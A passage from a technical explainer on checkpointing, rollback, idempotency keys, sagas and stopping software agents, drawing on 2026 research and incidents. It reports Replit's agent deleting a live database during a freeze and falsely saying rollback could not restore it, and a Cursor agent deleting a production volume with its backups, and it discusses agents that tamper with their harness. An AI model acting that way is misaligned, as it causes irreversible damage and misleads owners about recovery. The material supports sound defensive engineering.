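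The frozen copies use up memory. Without a limit, DeltaBox's memory use grew 4.7-fold within 28 checkpoints. The system can therefore discard old copies and restore from a saved image, which takes 9.29 milliseconds. The time saved matters most for agents that roll back at almost every step. An invoice agent that rolls back once a week would hardly benefit, because even a one-second checkpoint is short compared with the time it spends on an invoice.

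### How often to save

Saving checkpoints frequently takes time, but each failure destroys more work when they are far apart. Let C be the time needed to save a checkpoint, M the average time between failures, and T the interval between checkpoints. Saving takes up a share C/T of the running time. A failure destroys half an interval of work on average, so lost work takes up a further share T/(2M).

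Overhead = C/T + T/(2M)

The total is lowest when the two parts are equal. This gives the formula that John Young published in 1974.

T = √(2CM)

If a checkpoint takes 10 seconds and failures come every 2 hours on average, the best interval is about 6.3 minutes and the overhead about 5%. The interval doesn't need to be exact, since halving or doubling it raises the overhead only to about 6.6%. If a checkpoint takes 11 milliseconds, close to DeltaBox's figure, the best interval drops to about 12 seconds and the overhead to less than 0.2%. Checkpoints this fast make it reasonable for a harness to save after every step.

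Young's formula leaves out the time a restore takes, which is usually small. It also assumes that someone notices each failure at once, which is reasonable for a crash but not for an agent's less obvious errors.

If the error in the same example goes undetected for 30 minutes, the harness will have saved four or five checkpoints that contain it. The newest clean checkpoint will be about 33 minutes old on average, so the overhead rises from 5% to roughly 30%. Saving more often barely helps, because the half hour of work done after the error is lost whatever the interval.

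How far back the checkpoints go matters more when failures are detected slowly. Hermes keeps at most 20 checkpoints per project by default. A harness that saved one every 12 seconds under the same limit could roll back only four minutes. Keeping fewer of the older checkpoints, for example one per hour and then one per day, allows rollback to earlier states without much extra storage.

### Going back far enough

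Coding agents often meet this problem when they install the software a project needs. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up the DataHub project. At step 7 it installed version 17 of Node, a program that runs JavaScript. That version was incompatible with the project's web interface, but the conflict appeared only at step 14. Undoing the last command would have left the wrong version in place, while starting over would have discarded the sound work of the first three steps.

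HerAgent groups commands into blocks that serve one purpose, such as installing a programming language, and tests each block before saving a checkpoint. If a block fails and local repairs don't help, HerAgent uses a language model to identify from the logs which block probably introduced the error, then restores the checkpoint before that block. For DataHub, this means keeping steps 1 to 3 and repeating the rest with a different version of Node.

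The choice of boundaries made a large difference. HerAgent succeeded on 90.7% of 54 setup tasks, with up to three attempts at each. A version that cut the same kind of script into eight fixed chunks succeeded on 48.1%, and one that worked and rolled back one command at a time succeeded on 53.7%. The blocks also determine how HerAgent runs and tests the work, so the gap does not isolate the effect of rollback.

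HerAgent seldom rolled back. It did so 20 times across four sets of tasks, and 14 of those cases ended in success. Rollbacks took between 9.9 and 38.0 minutes on average on three of the sets, mainly because the later blocks had to run again. Local repairs took less than 5 minutes on average, which supports trying them first when the cause seems nearby.

### Repeating the same mistake

A restored agent has the same information it had the first time, so it is likely to make the same decision. Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026), in *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, ran a model on the same tasks several times with random sampling switched off. Before they injected a failure, paired runs contained the same calls and replies in 478 of 480 comparisons. An agent that samples its output at random may choose differently after a restore, but only by chance.

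If the agent's own plan caused the failure, restoring an earlier state erases the evidence against the plan along with the damage. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues judged a restore sufficient in only 35 of their 95 failed runs. The agent needs to keep some knowledge of the failed attempt.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent writes down what it has learned before it rolls back. The system saves the conversation and the project files each time the model is about to make a decision. When the agent is stuck, it can list up to 80 of these checkpoints, choose one and write a note about what failed and what to try instead. The system then restores the files and the conversation to that point and adds the note, along with any from earlier rollbacks. It takes earlier model replies and tool results from a log, so it does not have to run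 those steps again.

It was tested on 82 engineering tasks, each with a hidden checklist of 5 to 12 requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learned only which requirement it had failed first. A run ended unsuccessfully after five consecutive failures on the same requirement.

| Strategy | Success with GPT-5.4 | Success with GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% | 33.7% |
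| Continue, with a second model reviewing every action | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Restart, with a record of earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| AgentRewind | 87.8% | 51.2% |

In one task, the agent had to repair an astronomy library and preserve six deliberately malformed test files. It made the repairs but then ran another program with the wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on could not recreate the files exactly. An agent that restarted recovered the files each time but lost its repairs, and failed 26 times. With AgentRewind, the agent went back to just before the faulty command, kept its repairs and used the right setting.

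A partial rollback could be worse than none. Without the note, AgentRewind's success rate with GPT-5.4 fell to 51.2%, below the 62.2% of agents that never rolled back. The rate was 43.9% when it restored the conversation but not the files, and 65.9% when it restored the files but not the conversation.

The test conditions favoured rollback in some respects. Every failed submission produced a prompt and accurate error message, which an agent paying invoices would rarely get. The researchers also designed the tasks themselves, and many involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks, rollback's advantage over continuing was smaller (83.1% against 78.7%), and restarting did worst at 70.8%. The runs on the engineering tasks had no limit on steps or computation, so the comparison did not hold these equal across strategies.

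*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Rollback-Induced Reflection, in which the agent can only request a rollback. The same language model, called separately as a reviewer, decides whether to grant it. The reviewer also checks the run without a request every four to eight steps, and sooner if the last check raised concerns. If it decides on a rollback, the reviewer looks for the stretch of the run that probably contains the cause. It then picks the latest checkpoint in that stretch at which the obstacle is absent, to save as much good work as possible.

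The method also separates information that stays true after a restore from information that doesn't. Suppose the invoice agent has learned that one supplier writes the month before the day, and has entered that supplier's invoice in the ledger. After a rollback to before the entry, the date format is still the same, but the entry is gone. If the agent's notes still listed the invoice as entered, the agent would skip it. Rollback-Induced Reflection therefore keeps the goal, facts about how the environment behaves, a history of attempts and an explanation of the latest failure. It takes the current state only from the restored checkpoint.

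Yu and colleagues tested the method with three language models on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require web searches and other tools. Depending on the model, its average success rate was 3.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. It came first in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was Qwen3.8-27B on the tool-use questions, where Reflexion, which gives the agent written feedback but restores nothing, scored 52.6% and the rollback method scored 50.7%. Yu and colleagues suggest that a limit of 24 steps left too little time to benefit from a rollback.

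On the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3, the plain agent succeeded 67.9% of the time. Adding only the lessons raised this to 70.5%, adding only rollback to 69.4%, and the full method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, to 76.8%. Rolling back more often did not make up for poorly chosen rollbacks. GA-Rollback, an earlier method, rolled back about three times per science task, compared with about once for Rollback-Induced Reflection. With DeepSeek-V3, it did worse on all three benchmarks than the plain agent, which never rolled back.

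### Rollback, restart or resume

When a failure is temporary, an agent can also carry on or start the whole task again. Panigrahy and colleagues compared how much energy these choices use. Their main experiment used the model Qwen3 30B on 30 tasks that it normally solved, such as managing files and booking trips with simulated tools. They interrupted each run with one temporary failure, either at the second call or about 70% of the way through.

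Restarting reset everything to the beginning. Resuming kept the conversation and the state of the tools, and added an error notice. Rollback returned both to the start of the user request that the agent was working on. The researchers divided the energy used by all runs, including failed ones, by the number of correct results. If S is the energy spent before the failure, R the average energy spent afterwards and p the chance of success, this measure equals (S + R) / p.

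Energy per correct result = (S + R) / p

A late tool error shows why the division matters.

| | Restart | Resume | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct runs out of 30 | 28 | 24 | 27 |
| Average energy per run (joules) | 1,711 | 1,208 | 1,295 |
| Energy per correct result (joules) | 1,833 | 1,510 | 1,439 |

Resuming used the least energy per run but failed most often, so rollback used less energy per correct result. Across all types of failure, whether restarting or resuming was more efficient depended on when the failure occurred. After an early failure, there was little work to repeat. Restarting succeeded in 112 of 120 runs, compared with 91 for resuming, and used 22% less energy per correct result. After a late failure, resuming used 24% less than restarting because there was much more work to preserve.

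After early tool failures, rollback used 22.5% less energy than resuming and about 3% less than restarting. After late ones, it used 20.2% less than restarting and about 3% less than resuming. The 3% differences were well within the variation between tasks. Rollback would still have been the best choice for a developer who had to use one response for every failure, because it used on average 6.5% more energy than the lowest-energy option for each type of failure, compared with 15.2% for always resuming and 18.7% for always restarting.

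Resuming did especially badly when a tool had accepted a wrong action without an error message. After early errors of this kind, 3 of 13 resumed runs ended correctly, compared with 12 of 13 restarted runs. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because the researchers left out runs in which the agent had corrected itself. But the result is consistent with AgentRewind, where agents that continued from a damaged state often stayed stuck.

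The ranking may not hold for other systems. The researchers measured one task at a time on a single computer, and with two other models, resuming was the cheapest tested option after late tool failures. Their simulated tools could also reverse a travel booking or a share trade as easily as a file change, which a real airline or stockbroker would not allow.

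## What rollback cannot undo

Suppose the bank did pay the supplier, and only the confirmation went missing. The harness restores the checkpoint from just after the manager's approval. The agent finds an approved invoice and no trace of a payment, so it sends another 10,000 dollars. The restore worked correctly, but the first payment was outside the recovery boundary.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues produced this result in the LangGraph framework, using an invoice workflow in which one step both sent the payment and fetched the receipt. LangGraph saves a checkpoint only after a step finishes. When the payment succeeded but the receipt request failed, the newest checkpoint still showed the invoice as approved and unpaid, so LangGraph reran the whole step and paid twice on one approval. If the receipt had been a separate step, LangGraph would have saved a checkpoint sooner, but a crash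 could still have occurred between the payment and the checkpoint.

### The output-commit problem

A harness can undo a message between two of the agent's own components by rolling both of them back, but it cannot roll back a bank or supplier that has received a message. Designers of fault-tolerant systems call this the output-commit problem. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must make sure that no later recovery will return it to a state in which it never sent that output.

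The traditional solution is to save enough information before each output to reconstruct the state that produced it. For a conventional program, a log of inputs may be enough, because the same inputs produce the same output. But the log doesn't show whether the output was sent before a crash. If the harness records a payment after sending it, a crash between the two steps leaves the payment unrecorded, while recording it first can leave a record of a payment that was never sent.

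Wu and colleagues tested both orders on 96 small workflows. They interrupted each one between the action and the record, then resumed it from the latest checkpoint. A workflow failed if it repeated a completed action or skipped one that had not happened.

| External action | Workflows | Failures when recording after acting | Failures when recording before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 30 | 28 | 29 |
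| Message | 31 | 29 | 30 |
| Creating or changing a resource | 35 | 33 | 34 |
| All | 96 | 90 | 93 |

The researchers placed every interruption exactly in the gap, so these figures don't measure how often a crash would happen there. They do show that reordering the two operations only exchanges one error for another. Which error is preferable depends on the action. A supplier will usually ask about a missing payment but may not mention a duplicate, whereas a fire alarm had much better go off twice than not at all.

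The gap closes if the action and its record are in the same database, because the database can then save both in a single transaction, which either takes effect completely or not at all. The company can do this for its own ledger and list of completed tasks, but not for a payment, which is made in a database that belongs to the bank.

### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key lets the agent safely repeat a request when it doesn't know whether the first one arrived. Before the payment, the harness creates a key, such as "invoice 4711, payment 1", and sends it with the request. The bank checks whether it has already handled that key. If it hasn't, it makes the payment and stores the key with its reply. If it has, it returns the stored reply without paying again. After a timeout, the harness resends the request with the same key, which pays the invoice if the first request never arrived and retrieves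 the missing confirmation if it did.

The bank has to support such keys and save each one together with the payment. Otherwise it could crash between the two and pay again when the agent repeated the request. The key also has to survive the agent's failure. If the harness generates a random key and loses it in the crash, the restored agent will send a different one. Services may also delete old keys after a while, so an agent restored from last month's checkpoint might repeat a payment whose key the bank no longer holds. A key blocks only repeats, so if the first request names the wrong account, the bank will still pay it.

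Language models make it harder to send the same key twice. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that transfers 500 dollars, using a random reference it generated as the key. A later step fails, and the framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer. The model then writes the request again with a new reference, so the bank finds no match and sends another 500 dollars. Both transfers look legitimate in the bank's records because each has its own reference.

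Zheng and colleagues tested whether restoring an agent could cause duplicate transfers. They connected Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Qwen3-32B, to a simulated bank that used references to detect duplicates. All ten runs with a restore produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test was small and covered only one model, but a stronger model would not necessarily do better, because random references are supposed to differ each time and a model that generates a new one after a restore is working correctly.

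Switching off random sampling does not fully solve this. Zheng and colleagues point out that rounding differences in graphics processors can still change a model's output. The effect may be small, since Panigrahy and colleagues found that their paired runs almost always matched. But a company that makes thousands of payments would still see occasional mismatches, and each could cost it the full amount of an invoice.

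A better solution is for the harness to create the key without involving the model. It can derive the key from facts that are the same before and after a restore, such as the invoice number and the approval number. The model can then reword the payment note without changing the key. The developer still has to decide what counts as the same payment. If the company pays an invoice in two instalments and the key contains only the invoice number, the bank will treat the second instalment as a repeat and not pay it.

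Rollback can also let an agent reuse an approval. Suppose a manager's approval is a digital token that the agent may use once. If the agent uses the token and is then restored to the moment after the approval, it holds the token again and has no memory of having used it. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, a service that checked only the token's signature accepted the used token in both attempts. A service that kept its own list of used tokens rejected every repeat. That list was outside the recovery boundary, so restoring the agent did not erase the entry.

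### Keeping a record of effects

The harness can keep a similar list of its own. Before it sends a payment, it records the invoice, the amount and the key in a log that rollbacks don't change. When the bank confirms the payment, the harness adds the bank's reference number. After a restore, it looks up each payment in this log before letting the agent make it.

If the log has no entry for the payment, the harness never sent it and the agent can go ahead. If the entry includes a confirmation, the harness passes the confirmation to the agent and does not send the payment again. If the entry has no confirmation, the payment may or may not have gone through, but the harness can use the log to find which payment to check and which key to use.

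All of this depends on the agent having no other way to act. If it can also run commands on a computer that stores the bank password, it may send a payment that the harness never logs.

The harness can check on a payment only if the service can look up requests by an identifier the sender chose, since the bank's own reference number was in the lost reply. If the bank finds the payment, there is no need to resend it. If it finds nothing, the payment may still be on its way. Resending with the original key is safer than sending a new request, because the bank will recognise the repeat even if the first request arrives late. Without a key, the harness has to wait until the bank can rule out a late transfer. Some services offer neither keys nor a lookup, so a person may have to phone the supplier.

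Agent frameworks offer different guarantees about repeating work after a restore. According to its documentation, CrewAI won't repeat completed work in a restored run. The LlamaIndex Workflows documentation asks developers to make any earlier work safe to repeat. LangGraph stores the results of completed tasks so that it can reuse them.

*Resume Means Resume* compares such promises with what the software does. Its tests used fixed scripts without a language model, so variation in model output could not affect the results. CrewAI repeated completed steps that had external effects, contrary to its documentation. LangGraph reused its stored results after a planned pause but repeated recorded work after a real crash. Moving a payment workflow from one framework to another could therefore cause duplicate payments without an error message.

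The same tests showed that an approval can produce several payments even when nothing crashes. A workflow waiting for a manager's answer may resume in more than one process, for example because two servers receive the answer. In 36 of 40 test settings, every process that resumed the workflow carried out the approved action. A fix required each process to claim the approval in shared storage before doing anything else, and in each of ten repetitions of the test, only one process proceeded. A single researcher did the work, and his test code was still private when he released the paper, so others could not yet check it.

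Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed, including emails that CrewAI sent twice. None of the 12 ensured that a tool call took effect exactly once. One of LangGraph's maintainers confirmed the problem and said it was hard to fix within the framework's design. The reports are mostly user complaints, so they show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

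### Comparing requests by their meaning

ACRFence is a proposed remedy for requests that a model rewrites after a restore. It sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call, along with its arguments and the branch of the run that made it. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. It is supposed to ignore details that change from run to run, such as timestamps and request numbers, and compare what the calls would do, such as the amount and recipient of a payment.

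If the new call means the same as a logged one, ACRFence returns the recorded reply without contacting the bank. If it means something different, for example because the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks it and shows the agent the earlier call. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch of the run, so a restored agent can still try something else on purpose. ACRFence also warns the agent if it is about to use an approval that it has already used up.

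The advantage over ordinary keys is that developers don't have to specify which details matter for every tool. But the comparison can be wrong. If the company owes the same supplier 10,000 dollars on each of two invoices, the comparing model might classify the second payment as a repeat of the first, leaving the second invoice unpaid. If the agent splits a repeated payment into two halves, the model might classify them as new payments. Zheng and colleagues tested the failures that ACRFence is meant to prevent, but not an implementation of ACRFence, and they name misclassification as an open problem. For payments, a key derived from the invoice seems safer where the bank supports it. Comparison by meaning may be more useful for tools that don't accept keys.

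### Compensating actions and sagas

The remedies so far only prevent the failure from happening again. To recover the 20,000 dollars already paid to the supplier, the company needs a compensating action, in this case a refund. In *Sagas* (1987), Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out how to organise such actions for database transactions that ran so long that other users had to wait for the locked data.

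A saga divides a long job into steps T1 to Tn, each of which is a complete transaction. Every step that might need undoing has a compensating action, C1 for T1 and so on. The system guarantees that either all the steps take effect, or the job stops after some step Tj and the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order.

Success: T1, T2, …, Tn

Failure after step j: T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

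The invoice agent might reserve 10,000 dollars in the department's budget (T1), pay the supplier (T2) and email a notice of payment (T3). If it then discovers the invoice was fraudulent, it sends a correction, requests a refund and releases the reserved money. It works backwards because later steps often depend on earlier ones. If it released the budget before it had the refund, another invoice might use money the company no longer had.

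Compensation also leaves other people's changes in place. Suppose the budget stood at 50,000 dollars before the agent reserved 10,000, and someone else then spent 5,000. Restoring the old figure would put the budget back at 50,000, ignoring the 5,000 spent. Compensation adds the reserved 10,000 back to the current 35,000, giving the correct figure of 45,000.

If other people continue working while an agent carries out a task, they can see and use its intermediate results. A supplier that has been paid may spend the money or ship the goods before the refund request arrives, and it may refuse to refund the payment. Because some actions are irreversible, the agent should take the steps that are easy to undo first and leave those actions until last. It should check the supplier's identity and reserve the budget before it sends any money.

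Compensating actions can fail too. A refund request may time out just like the original payment, so it needs its own idempotency key so the agent can retry it safely. If a rollback erases the bank's reference number, the agent may be unable to identify which payment to refund, so the log must survive the rollback.

Completing a task is sometimes better than undoing it. Garcia-Molina and Salem also describe forward recovery, in which the system resumes from a saved point and completes the remaining steps. If the payment was correct and only the email failed, the agent should resend the email without reversing the payment.

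Companies seem to reverse agents' actions fairly often. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 79% of respondents had done so and 42% reported lost revenue from agent failures. Kore.ai, which sells agent software, commissioned the survey, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### Five ways a correct restore can go wrong

A restored agent can be wrong about more than payments. *Safe to Resume?* identifies five ways a faithfully restored checkpoint can fail to match the agent's other state or the outside world. Wu and colleagues measured how often each occurred in 1,735 executions.

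| Failure mode | Example | Share of executions |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete internal state | The agent remembers validating a configuration file, but after a crash the system has rebuilt the file from an old template | 67.2% |
| Inconsistent checkpoint | The agent's memory includes a passed test, but the restored files predate the repair that it tested | 28.2% |
| External state mismatch | The restored list of recipients for confidential documents includes an employee who has since left | 11.4% |
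| Divergent replay | A random selection of tests finds a defect the first time, but a different selection after the restore misses it | 67.7% |
| Unrecorded external effects | The agent creates an access credential, loses the record of it and creates another, so the first stays active and untracked | 2.3% |

The executions came from running 347 tasks on each of five systems: LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B. Of these tasks, 241 involved work on a command line and 106 involved operating systems, databases or a simulated household. The researchers let the model DeepSeek-V4 finish each task, then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint and repeated the relevant steps. A group of language-model agents looked for mismatches. The researchers also inspected every case by hand and found the automated verdicts 99.5% accurate.

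A mismatch counted if it involved something that could affect the task's outcome. The 67.2% figure means that about two thirds of the restores left at least one important item in the wrong version, not that two thirds of the tasks failed. The tasks ran normally until the researchers chose to restore them, so the study measures what can go wrong in a restore, not how often agents need one.

Internal mismatches depend heavily on how much a system saves. Incomplete state occurred in 84% of executions on the four systems that save only their own records or the project's files, and in none on E2B, which copies the whole machine. Inconsistent checkpoints occurred only on Hermes and Cline, which can restore files and conversation to different moments. But E2B's complete snapshots did not prevent divergent replay, which occurred in half of its executions, or external state mismatches, which occurred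 in 16%.

The rate of divergent replay is probably lower for a single repeat, because the researchers repeated the steps three times in each case and counted any important difference in the output. Divergence may be welcome if the agent's plan caused the failure, since the agent should then try another plan. It becomes a problem when the agent applies an approval or test result from the first attempt to a second attempt that does something different. Repeated restores also give a risky decision more chances to come out the way someone wants. For example, a build that fails a random test nine times may pass on the tenth.

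More precise instructions can reduce this variation. Wu and colleagues found that replays diverged when the restored state left out the order of the steps, the conditions for success or details of the software environment. They also counted 1,357 phrases in the agents' state whose meaning depended on when or where someone read them. The most common was "now", with 222 uses. An agent told to pay every invoice "due now" will pay a different set if a restore makes it repeat the instruction a week later. Replacing "now" with a fixed date, such as "by 7 October", avoids this problem.

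The 2.3% for unrecorded external effects is low because most of the tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments. Few made lasting changes through an outside service, such as a payment that a restore could duplicate. An invoice agent makes such a change on almost every run, so the 96 workflows described earlier are a better guide to its risk, although they don't measure how often crashes occur. The 2.3% might also be slightly too low because the automated search missed about one in ten of these cases.

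### Replit and PocketOS

When an agent has done serious damage, its owner first needs to know whether a usable copy of the data exists. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. By his account on X, the agent deleted his live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing, and then told him that a rollback could not restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

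Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. The agent's false statement could have done as much harm as the deletion, because an owner who believed it might have abandoned a recoverable database. An agent has no special knowledge of its host's backups, so whoever supervises it should check the backups directly, preferably by restoring a copy alongside the damaged system.

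Accounts differ on how much data survived a deletion at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. In the first detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, founder Jer Crane says the company was using the coding agent Cursor with the model Claude Opus 4.6 in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent ran into a problem with its login details and tried to solve it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the live database, and one request deleted both the database and the volume's backups.

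Crane wrote a day later that the newest backup he could recover was three months old. His company had restored it, but its customers were missing three months of reservations. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) also lists "significant data loss".

Later accounts report that the data was recovered. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery that Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that his staff had restored the backups within 30 minutes of his contact with Crane. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post on Railway's blog, that the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire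 database gets their data* (2026), describes the recovery as "apparently in full".

PocketOS lost access to three months of data for about two days and then got it back, so the early reports of lasting loss are out of date. Railway, which had an interest in saying so, said nothing was missing, but Crane also described the data as restored.

The two companies also explained the missing backups differently. Crane wrote that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume itself, so deleting the volume destroyed both. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, and that Railway also kept separate disaster backups at another site. A reply in the Railway support forum thread *What are best practices for backing up the production data?* mentions work to decouple backups from volumes so that deleting a volume can't delete its backups. This supports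 Crane's point that the ordinary backups were not independent enough. A checkpoint protects against an agent's mistakes only if the agent doesn't have permission to delete it.

While it was in use, the old backup created an external state mismatch, because the database had gone back to January while the payment company Stripe had continued from April. Customers who had joined in the previous three months no longer had accounts in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane's staff used calendars, emails and Stripe's payment records to reconstruct the missing bookings.

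Railway's dashboard waited 48 hours before permanently deleting a volume, but the interface that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since extended the delay to that interface and to the backups. Such a delay gives someone time to cancel an action before it becomes irreversible. It suits deletions well, because the owner rarely needs the data to disappear immediately, but it suits urgent payments less well.

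### Knight Capital

Removing a faulty software update is also a kind of rollback, and it can do harm if the outside world has already adapted to the update. This happened on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker whose software divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. The software was an ordinary program with no language model. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the American securities regulator. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

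Knight had written new code for a trading programme that began that day. The code marked the programme's orders with a flag that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the part that counted completed trades, so Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after that change.

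A technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.

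While the orders continued, Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still carried the flag, which now triggered Power Peg on those servers too. The SEC found in its order that this made the problem worse, but it did not separate the resulting losses from those the eighth server had already caused.

The old software was safe only while no orders carried the flag. Knight restored it on those seven servers and let the flagged orders continue, a combination that had never occurred there before. A safer rollback would have stopped the flagged orders first. Installing the new code on the eighth server would also have removed the immediate cause, but the staff had not yet identified that cause.

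In about 45 minutes, Knight Capital's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. This left the firm with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales. No software version could reverse these trades, and Knight lost more than $460 million on the positions. It also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). The SEC found, among other failings, that Knight had no clear guidance for technical staff on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

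## Freezing and stopping

Knight Capital's trading system kept sending orders while staff searched for the cause of the unwanted trades. A supervisor can freeze a system before anyone has found the cause of a failure. Freezing prevents further actions and, if done carefully, preserves the evidence. But an agent usually has several tasks under way at once, and some of them continue after the agent has stopped.

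### What a stop has to settle

Suppose a manager presses a stop button just after the invoice agent has sent a payment. If the harness kills the agent at once, the bank may complete a payment that is missing from the ledger. The harness could instead wait for the next consistent stopping point, when the agent is between actions and its memory, files and log agree. Checkpoints use the same kind of point. Waiting keeps the records in order but gives a misbehaving agent time to do more harm. The wait also needs a time limit, because a request never finishes if its reply is lost. When the limit expires, the harness should record the outcome as unknown and stop the agent anyway.

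Queued jobs have to be handled separately. If the agent has scheduled ten payments with the bank for the next morning, the bank will send them whether or not the agent is running, unless someone cancels them.

A lock prevents two programs from changing the same file at once. If the frozen agent keeps its lock on the ledger, nobody in the accounts department can use the ledger. If the lock expires during the freeze, a clerk may change the ledger, and the agent may overwrite those changes when it resumes. The harness should therefore release the lock when it freezes the agent, and make the agent reacquire it and reread the file before continuing.

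A stopped agent can't use its bank login, but a script or a second agent with a copy of the login still can. Revoking the login blocks them only if the bank checks for revocations. Some access tokens keep working until they expire.

If the harness stops child agents while their parent can still start new ones, the parent may treat the stopped children as crashed and replace them. It is safer to block the parent from starting new agents first, then stop the children, and then check what is still running.

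Finally, someone has to decide who may restart the agent and on what evidence. Many servers automatically restart any program that exits, so an agent that a supervisor has killed may be running again within seconds.

Freezing or stopping an agent should not depend on the model's cooperation. Lemkin's freeze at Replit was only an instruction to the agent, and nothing enforced it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a policy engine outside the model that can intervene at seven points, from when the agent forms a plan to when the audit record is written. The engine can order six kinds of intervention, including a pause. An action goes ahead only if every control layer that applies to it approves, so a broken layer blocks the action. Tallam has tested the core of the engine, which reaches a decision in under ten microseconds,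 but not the full system with live agents.

### Three ways to stop a machine

Builders of industrial machinery have long had to choose between a fast stop and an orderly one. IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, and Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* describes them plainly. Each category has a close counterpart for software agents, though the standard doesn't cover such agents.

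| Category | Machine | Software agent | Main drawback for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off at once | The harness kills the agent's programs and blocks its access immediately | Half-finished actions and lost memory |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | The harness completes or abandons the current action, updates the log, then ends the programs and withdraws the credentials | Time for more harm, and dependence on a working harness |
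| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, and the power stays on | The agent pauses between actions with its memory, programs and credentials intact | It can act again at any moment |

A fast stop can be less safe than a slower one. Universal Robots' *Glossary* says that in a category 0 stop, a robot arm can leave its programmed path because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path until it stands still. Machines can also coast after losing power, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people not to enter the area until the coasting ends. Similarly, a request that has already reached a bank can still go through after the software agent that sent it is stopped.

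A category 1 stop relies on a working controller, so Universal Robots uses category 0 when the safety-related part of the control system has a fault. The same reasoning applies to an agent that has tampered with its harness. For ordinary failures, a supervisor can combine both kinds of stop. Kubernetes, a system for running programs on groups of servers, first asks a program to shut down and by default kills it if it is still running after 30 seconds.

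Category 2 corresponds to the pause that most agent software offers, in which the agent waits with its login still active. This suits a planned wait for a manager's approval. For machines, however, wenglor's *Stop Category* restricts category 2 to changes of operating mode and rules it out for shutdown when there is danger. A company that suspects its agent of misusing the bank account would likewise be wise to withdraw the agent's login rather than pause it.

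Unlike cutting a motor's power, which removes the force behind the movement, killing an agent's program on one server does not stop its jobs on other servers. An immediate stop therefore works best at a gateway through which all of the agent's actions must pass. Killing the program also erases anything it held only in memory, such as the plan for its next step. When a second's delay is acceptable, the harness can block the gateway and save a snapshot of the machine before shutting it down, so that investigators can see what the agent was about to do.

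### Stopping in traffic

A robot arm usually stands in a fenced area where stopping harms nobody, but an automated car has to find a place to stop among other road users. Engineers call the state it tries to reach the minimal risk condition. SAE International, which publishes the standard vocabulary for automated driving, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car may reach it by stopping in its lane or by pulling over first.

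UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while a driver remains available. If the driver does not respond to a request to take over, the system can start slowing the car 10 seconds after the request, or sooner after a severe failure. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. From 130 km/h, a car braking at that rate takes about nine seconds and 163 metres to stop. The system must switch itself off at the end of the manoeuvre. The car may not move off without manual input, and the driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine.

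Those rules are meant for vehicles with someone in the driver's seat. Germany's Road Traffic Act, amended in 2021 to allow driverless vehicles in approved areas, requires a minimal risk condition that gives the greatest possible safety to passengers and everyone else, with due regard to the traffic. It also requires a technical supervisor who can deactivate the vehicle or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. California has addressed the problem of driverless cars that stay in the way. Under Assembly Bill 1777, whose requirements took effect in July 2026, emergency officials can declare an area off limits, and the operator then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

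### The Cruise car that moved again

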